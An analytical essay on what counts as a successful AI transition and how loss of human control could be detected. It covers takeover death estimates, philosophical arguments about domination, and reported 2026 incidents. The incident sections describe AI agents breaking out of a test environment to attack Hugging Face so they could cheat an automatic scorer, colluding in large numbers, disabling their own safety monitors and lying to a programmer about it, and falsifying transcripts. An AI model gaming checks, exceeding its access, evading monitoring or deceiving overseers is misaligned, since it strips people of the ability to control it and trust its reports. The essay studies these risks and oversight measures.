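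He gives three reasons why AIs might kill people. The main one is industrial expansion. AIs that wanted as many factories and computers as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and everybody would die unless the AIs made an effort to protect them. Killing people might also help AIs win or keep power. Nate Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that using people for spare parts sounds easier than watching them closely enough to stop them building a rival superintelligence. Finally, AIs might actively want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing them, perhaps because training left the AIs with odd preferences about humans.

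Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent from industrial expansion, 5 percent from the takeover itself (if expansion doesn't kill everyone), and 4 percent from AIs that want people dead. If these are independent, humanity's chance of surviving all three is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78 percent, which is close to his overall figure. Even if humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people, or nearly three billion, to die.

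His main reason for expecting survivors is that sparing people would delay the AIs' expansion very little, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. For AIs planning a billion years ahead, a year is a billionth of that time, so they would need to care about humans only very slightly to accept the delay. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that they would care that much, either because of their training or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. But he sees a 20 percent chance that slight concern wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be impatient, or compete so fiercely that none would risk the delay, or never act on such a small priority. That leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 percent, that slight concern would protect people from the expansion. He then raises this figure because AIs might care a lot, or might not want to expand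 quickly.

One commenter put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent, because training good enough to make an AI care about humans in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover. At 12 percent, the same calculation gives people about a 10 percent chance instead of 68.

Yudkowsky and Soares are even more pessimistic. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare themselves to someone who sees a friend about to drink poison and shouts "You'll die!" In their analogy, a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave him paralysed from the neck down, and that possibility is no reason to drink the poison.

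They also doubt that an AI's slight concern for people would do them much good. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they point out that people who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked humans might likewise want to edit them. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. Or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

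People survive in several of these examples, so the examples are better evidence that survivors might have bad lives than that no one would survive. Greenblatt would also count heavily edited people as dead, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. The rest depends on how training would shape an AI able to take over, and nobody has studied such a system. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the chance that a takeover would kill billions was closer to 50 percent than 99 percent.

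These odds determine how much it matters whether a standard requires control as well as survival. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a takeover and nothing else can go wrong. Greenblatt's estimate then implies a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 30 percent chance that people survive without control. The transition has a 90 percent chance of success if survival is enough, but only 60 percent if humans must also keep control. If 95 percent of takeovers killed everyone, the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to two. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore get nearly the same answer from either standard.

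Greenblatt thinks the number of deaths should make little difference to what people do now, partly because survivors would still have lost their power and the future would probably be much worse. This reasoning assumes that survival without control is bad, which is the point in dispute.

People who survive without control might still live quite well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that in a likely future, humanity never regains power, but people enjoy whatever quality of life a small share of the world's resources can provide. But in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz writes that humans are unlikely to survive for long once AIs control the future.

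### A kind master is still a master

Suppose the hopeful forecast is right, and people live long, healthy and interesting lives under an AI they can't remove. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, they would still be unfree, because power that people can't control dominates them even if its holder never uses it. Similarly, a horse isn't free when its rider lets it wander wherever it likes but can pull on the reins at any moment.

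In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to AI. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, lays out his argument in four steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow thinks the third step applies even to an AI that interferes only for people's own good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It wouldn't be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted before it acted. He thinks citizens are free under a government only if they can overthrow it when it stops listening, and they could hardly overthrow a superintelligence. He also says that people who depended on an AI's goodwill would fail Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without needing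 to bow and scrape.

If people somehow knew that a kind AI would never change, they would have no reason to worry that it might, but Sparrow's objection would remain because the AI would still have the power.

Luck explains why it matters whether Sparrow is right. Most people will board a plane despite a small risk of a crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended after several traumatic days, they would refuse to board, whatever the odds of a crash. Likewise, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for people, they needn't work out how likely a superintelligence is to be friendly.

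But Luck objects that the argument applies equally to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could overthrow him, and nobody could meet him as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God doesn't exist, however good he would be. Anyone who would welcome a good God has to reject one of the argument's steps.

Luck rejects the first step because he thinks people shouldn't want complete freedom. He imagines humanity growing rich and decadent with an AI's help, becoming afraid of aliens, and setting out to destroy them all. An AI that can't act against human wishes would let this happen, but one that can would intervene. The second AI dominates humanity, but the future it brings about is clearly better. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive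 children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults are like children.

Luck's example shows that people might want something able to stop them from committing atrocities, but not that they need a master with power over everything else. The comparison with God also doesn't address the worry about reliability. Luck's God is good by definition, whereas an AI is good only if its makers succeeded in making it so, and Luck isn't particularly confident that they would.

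### Whether people would miss the power

Many people already have little control over their government. A farmer in a dictatorship can't remove his rulers. If an AI replaced them, cured his daughter's malaria and stopped the police from beating him, he would probably find it odd to hear that the AI transition had failed. Citizens of a working democracy would lose more control, though each has only one vote among millions.

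Someone who thinks only welfare matters can therefore say that control is valuable only when it improves people's lives. Humans also rule badly, according to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Davidson calls them selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that aligned AI could do better in all three respects. He thinks refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake".

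The obvious reply to the argument from welfare is that people want to run their own lives even when somebody else would do it better. A woman may know that her parents would choose a more suitable husband for her and still insist on choosing for herself. But an AI could leave her that choice and govern only what she now leaves to ministers and central bankers, and she might hardly notice the difference. On Pettit's view she would still be unfree, because the AI could take the choice away, but it's hard to say how much this should weigh against curing most diseases. The argument from welfare makes a good case that such a life could be much better than extinction, and for some people better than life today, but it doesn't show that people would lose nothing.

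Davidson's point also concerns AI that is aligned, and one that seized power against everyone's wishes evidently wasn't, at least in that respect.

### Whether a human ruler would be better

In the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, whereas people who fear AI takeover sometimes assume that any human ruler would be preferable. He argues that evolution often favoured humans who were selfish when they could get away with it, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it far more closely than anyone can watch a child. He also thought the AI models of early 2025 were nicer, more patient and more honest than most people.

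But few humans or AIs would seize power, and the ones that did would probably have worse values than average. This could reverse the comparison, because nobody knows much about the values of future AI. For example, suppose the average human's values score 0 and the average AI's score 1, and both groups follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for humans and 3 for AIs. If only those that score below −2 would seize power, the AIs that did so would score −3.6 on average and the humans −2.4, even though AIs as a whole score higher than humans.

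Davidson partly disagrees, arguing that whether an AI seizes power depends more on its willingness to cooperate and accept correction than on how good its goals are. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but they might have had more success with its other values. A human who takes over is likely to be unusually self-obsessed and may be vengeful or sadistic, which makes deliberate cruelty on a vast scale more likely than under an AI with strange interests. An AI would probably also make fewer stupid mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid many of them by taking an AI's advice.

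Davidson gives several good reasons to doubt his conclusion. Most humans, even unpleasant ones, like friendship, games and happiness, so a human ruler might fill the future with some of these. A dictator may also behave better once his power is secure, because he has less to gain from hurting people. And developers may come to train AI mostly on automated tasks, which reward it for making steady progress and not wasting resources. An AI with those drives could use most of the future for something worthless. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

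Greenblatt's estimates matter here too. If an AI takeover has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone and a human takeover has none, an AI ruler would have to give survivors lives at least a third better to make up for it. (This counts only human lives. Davidson is also concerned with what the ruler does with the rest of the universe.)

If Davidson is right, AI rule might be the lesser of two evils, but that doesn't make it a success. His comparison is still a problem for anyone who would count rule by a cruel human dictator as a success and rule by a kind AI as a failure, since how a ruler treats people seems to matter at least as much as whether the ruler is human.

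### An AI that does what people really want

The most appealing form of AI rule would aim at what humans would want on reflection, a goal Yudkowsky named "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004. Nobody could write these wishes down in advance, because people learn what they want partly by discovering what is possible. The AI would have to keep improving its understanding of what humans want and never settle on one doctrine.

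One difficulty is that people may want to stay in control even after long reflection. Humans have spent most of their history trying to gain more power over disease, hunger and one another, and they usually dislike losing it. If they would still want control after reflection, an AI that ruled permanently would be denying them one of the things it was supposed to deliver, even if it never harmed anybody.

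A faithful AI could give control back whenever people asked. Most people would consider such an AI a good servant, but Sparrow could still object that they would keep control only as long as the AI chose to let them. To meet his objection, people would need a way to remove the AI whether or not it consented.

### Three kinds of handover

How people came to live under AI rule also matters, as does whether they can end it:

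- **Chosen and revocable:** the public puts an AI in charge and can dismiss it. For example, a city might let an AI run its transport and water supply, vote every four years on whether to continue, and keep enough engineers to take over.
- **Chosen and final:** people agree to give an AI power that they can never take back, perhaps in a worldwide referendum.
- **Imposed:** AI systems seize power, or a company or government puts them in charge without asking everyone else.

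A revocable handover is fairly easy to defend, provided that people could really manage without the AI. Pettit could accept it too, since the public would control how the AI used its power.

A final handover is harder to judge. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. But people sometimes have good reason to bind themselves. Countries that don't trust one another might give an AI permanent control of their nuclear weapons, because an arrangement that any of them could cancel wouldn't protect the others. That would still be much less drastic than giving up all their powers.

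Consent to permanent AI rule would also weaken over time. If 90 percent of the world's people voted for it, about 800 million would have it imposed on them at once. A century later, almost everyone who voted would be dead, and nearly everyone alive would be living under a ruler they had never chosen and couldn't remove. Their great-grandparents' referendum would make little difference to them. Giving each generation a vote would avoid this, but it would make the handover revocable.

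*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose power to AI. The loss can begin as a series of handovers that people are able to take back, and become final without anybody choosing that, because AI may weaken the voting and consumer choice that people would need to reverse it.

The next table shows how the main forms of the standard judge the three kinds of handover, assuming that people live well afterwards.

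| Form of the standard | Chosen and revocable | Chosen and final | Imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Humanity survives and keeps control | Passes | Fails, unless choosing once is enough | Fails |
| Carlsmith's Safety | Passes | Passes | Fails if the AI went rogue |
| The acute risk period ends | Passes if nobody can build a catastrophic AI | Same condition | Same condition |
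| No existential catastrophe | Passes if the future is good enough | Same condition | Same condition |
| Existential security | Passes if existential risk stays low | Same condition | Same condition |

The last three rows don't mention consent. Someone following maxipok would accept an imposed handover if it led to a wonderful future, and reject a chosen one if it wasted most of humanity's potential. Keeping people alive and comfortable on Earth might take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could reach. If the AI used the rest for something worthless, the outcome would fail the fourth bar even if everybody on Earth was happy and had voted for it. Yudkowsky and Soares take this view in a footnote to their page on whether AIs would care about humans, where they call humanity's confinement to a "terrarium" a waste of a universe.

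The bishop, the libertarian and the father could all oppose a machine that would probably kill or rule them, but they might disagree about whether survival without human control is a failure. If the AI proved kind, the father might accept even an imposed handover, because his daughter would grow up safe. The libertarian would reject an imposed handover however well the daughter lived, and might also reject a permanent one. The bishop would probably want to know whether the AI left people free to worship, and whether he could trust it to keep doing so.

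## How anyone could tell that the standard has been met

The bishop wanted to know whether he could trust a kind AI to stay kind, and the same worry applies to every form of the standard. People can use a standard only if they can tell whether they have met it. The minimal success standard is hard to check because both failures it covers, extinction and permanent loss of control, are difficult to observe.

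### What nobody can observe

If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to record it, so anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived so far. People who lose control may still be around to notice, but the standard counts only a permanent loss, and nobody can tell on any given date that the loss is permanent. People who had lived under an AI for 300 years might still overthrow it the following year. People who appear to be in control today could lose it next year, or could have lost it already without knowing, as in Greaves's example of a secret lock-in.

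People therefore have to judge how likely failure is, and the obvious way to do this is to wait and see. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that AI is safe and that it carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe every year. Her estimate of the yearly risk is then 1 percent. Ten uneventful years pass. A safe world was bound to get through them, but a dangerous one had an 82 percent chance of doing so too, because 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.82. Her probability that the world is dangerous falls from 50 percent to

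0.82 / (0.82 + 1) = 45 percent

and her estimate of the yearly risk falls from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. After 30 quiet years it would be 0.7 percent. She would have to wait about 146 years for it to reach 0.1 percent. If she had been certain from the start that the risk was 1 percent, no number of quiet years would change her mind.

Even this may be too generous, because the calculation assumes that the danger is the same every year. If companies release much more capable systems every few months, ten years without a disaster are mostly evidence about systems that nobody uses any more.

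The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that the woman can learn something from surviving, even though she couldn't have observed her own death. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him has good reason to think they meant to miss, because he would almost certainly have died if they had aimed at him. But the woman learns very little from ten quiet years, because a dangerous world would probably have had them too.

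### What experts estimate

Another approach is to ask people who work on AI. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading venues. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

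The answers changed with the wording. Another version of the question asked about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question. Both can't be right, since a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but describing how the disaster could happen may have made it easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

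Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to framing the questions in terms of extinction at all. The gap between the two versions gives this objection some support, but it shows only that the answers are unstable. The true risk could as easily be above 5 percent as below it.

Answers also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event about AI risk at Harvard put a similar question to their audience, the mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, but these people had chosen to attend. The comparison with researchers isn't exact, because the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to choose from.

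As a test of the minimal standard, the question's main weakness is that it combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who answers 5 percent might be thinking almost entirely of extinction, or almost entirely of a world where people live on without power. Another might leave out a comfortable life under AI rule because it seems less severe than extinction. The survey therefore can't show how much the third bar adds to the second.

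Waiting won't soon settle whose estimate of the risk is right. Suppose one person puts the risk over the next century at 5 percent and another puts it at 50 percent, and both spread it evenly over the years. The first gives a 99.5 percent chance of getting through the next decade and the second gives 93 percent, so ten years without a catastrophe would only slightly favour the first estimate.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The outcome will be known by the end of 2050. But someone who predicts smaller disasters well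 may still be poor at predicting whether humanity will permanently lose power.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

People can learn more from small failures of control than from years without incident, because they survive to study the failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR is a non-profit that assesses AI risks, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked with it on the investigation.

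Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would mark their work, so that they could cheat. The scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get round. Although this was far from an attempt to rule the world, and some agents refused to take part, hundreds acted together in a way that none of their makers wanted. Some began collecting access that might be useful to the whole group, whatever their own tasks were.

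The delay before anyone responded is better evidence about human control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that an internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the test runs and locked away the model mainly responsible. Its staff could still reverse the situation, but they didn't know they needed to until about a week after the attack began.

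OpenAI argues that better safeguards would have prevented most of this. The monitoring it uses elsewhere was not running on these tests. OpenAI found afterwards that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind an alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This indicator is useful because an outsider could set off an alert and time the response. But OpenAI accepts that future incidents may differ from this one.

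Monitoring can also fail, as two later cases showed. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes an agent that switched off safety alerts on 3 October during an internal coding job. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor and told the human programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet and was trying to work out whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, concludes that the safeguards are themselves vulnerable to the AI they monitor.

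The number of such incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks as well as on how its AI behaves, so the number can rise even when there are fewer incidents. OpenAI disclosed six in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October, including two that it called "critical" but took months to discover or disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). If a company has 20 incidents one year and finds 30 percent of them, it reports six. If it has ten the next year and finds 90 percent, it reports nine, although the number of incidents has halved.

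The pauses in training are evidence that people can still choose to stop. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. Ruiz, in *Did OpenAI lose control?*, reports a second pause in September, after agents escaped a test environment and probed government websites.

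OpenAI reported that its response to the July incident was costly and delayed its research, which makes the first pause better evidence than a promise to be careful. But the accounts of the pauses don't suggest that the AI tried to prevent them, so they don't show whether people could stop a system that resisted. OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again, and its pauses didn't apply to its competitors.

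### How much AI research AI leads

Incidents show sudden failures of control, but people could also hand AI research over to AI gradually. To find out whether this is happening, Anthropic built an index of how much of this work its model Claude does. The scale, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

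The figure is rough. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that no standard method exists for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

Even a perfect figure would measure delegation, not loss of control. Claude could lead all the research while people kept the ability to stop it, or lead only a tenth and still plant a flaw that nobody found. The monitoring figures that Anthropic published alongside the index are more revealing. An automatic monitor checks every action of about 30,000 agents before they carry it out, and blocks about one action in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people see about 50 of them. Business Today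 reports that one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people see about one in every one to two million. They may catch the worst cases, but only if the AI systems pick the right 50 for them to see.

People's limited attention also gives companies a reason to supervise less. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study in which Anthropic found that its agents spend around 80 percent of each session waiting for a human. A rival that cut some of the waiting might move faster.

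A better indicator would compare the growth of AI-led research with people's ability to check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of both. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that existing evidence is insufficient, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself extremely fast, may be hard to detect or rule out before it happens.

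In November, METR, an outside group, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in control of the process, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The findings are reassuring about the autumn of 2026 but are much weaker evidence about the following autumn, because faster progress makes any measurement go out of date sooner.

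### Tests for declaring the danger past

Engineers who build railways and nuclear power stations write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies have begun to publish similar arguments. METR (2026) reviewed one about the automation of AI research, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility of AI research accelerating substantially at an early stage. Six months later, METR found an acceleration of about that kind in its own investigation.

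The review shows why a safety case needs a critic who doesn't work for the company. Even with such a critic, a safety case covers only one system or one company. A case that the whole AI transition had met the minimal standard would have to cover systems that other people own, including those that don't exist yet.

Outside auditors can check a company's claims, but how much they learn depends on what the company shows them. The METR team that studied the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose which dates the team could investigate and could redact non-public information. The team used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the investigation's narrow scope, which left out OpenAI's earlier training incidents and its plans for fixing the problem.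 METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Redaction was a bigger problem in the November investigation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details might show other developers how to go faster. The evidence people need to judge the danger could also increase it. A company could partly avoid this problem by giving several independent teams full access and letting each publish its conclusions. Anthropic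 plans something similar. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that evaluators from several organisations will work inside the company with access comparable to its staff's.

Other people want audits that companies can't refuse. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash, required by law if companies don't volunteer it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by their agents and have the most serious cases investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers.

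Auditors and companies can also disagree about what a result means. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold called "dramatic acceleration". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks, based on her reading of the report and the policy, that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis. If people can disagree about whether a company has crossed its own threshold, they will probably disagree much more about whether the world is safe.

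Audits of willing companies can't reveal what everyone else is doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes trends that led the company to call for a global plan for slowing down, which The Next Web covers in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Before slowing down, each company would want proof that its rivals were doing the same, and getting that proof requires inspectors who can look for hidden projects.

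A search can be far more informative than waiting. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody is secretly building a dangerous AI, and inspectors would find such a project 80 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2 percent

The woman in the earlier example would need 80 quiet years to get evidence that strong. Inspectors who look for hidden computers can't tell whether the AI people are allowed to run is safe.

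### Declaring it too early or too late

How much evidence is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the chance that the danger remains, E the cost of declaring it past too early, and W the cost of waiting when the world is already safe. Declaring it past is the better choice if

q < W / (E + W)

If a premature declaration would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary wait, q has to be below 1 percent. Someone who starts at 5 percent would come very close to that threshold after one clean inspection like the one above, while someone who starts at 50 percent would need three to get below it.

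This works only if the inspections could not all miss the same danger. Three teams that rely on the same records from the same company might all make the same mistake. The records may also be wrong. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

The harm from declaring the danger past too early would probably be delayed. Governments might close their inspection agencies and let companies connect AI to armies and power grids, then find that they could not undo this when something went wrong. If they waited too long, people would die of diseases that AI could have cured, and a temporary authority with the power to search any data centre might become permanent. AI companies would benefit financially from an early declaration, and officials whose jobs depend on the emergency would benefit from a late one, so neither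 group should decide alone.

Governments could avoid some of these drawbacks by lifting restrictions in stages. They might allow larger training runs for two years, keep the inspectors at work, and restore the old limits if the results were bad. This would also produce better evidence than a total halt, since it would test somewhat more capable systems while people could still switch them off. Staged lifting would not help with the launch of an AI that nobody could switch off, because governments could not restore the old limits if it failed.
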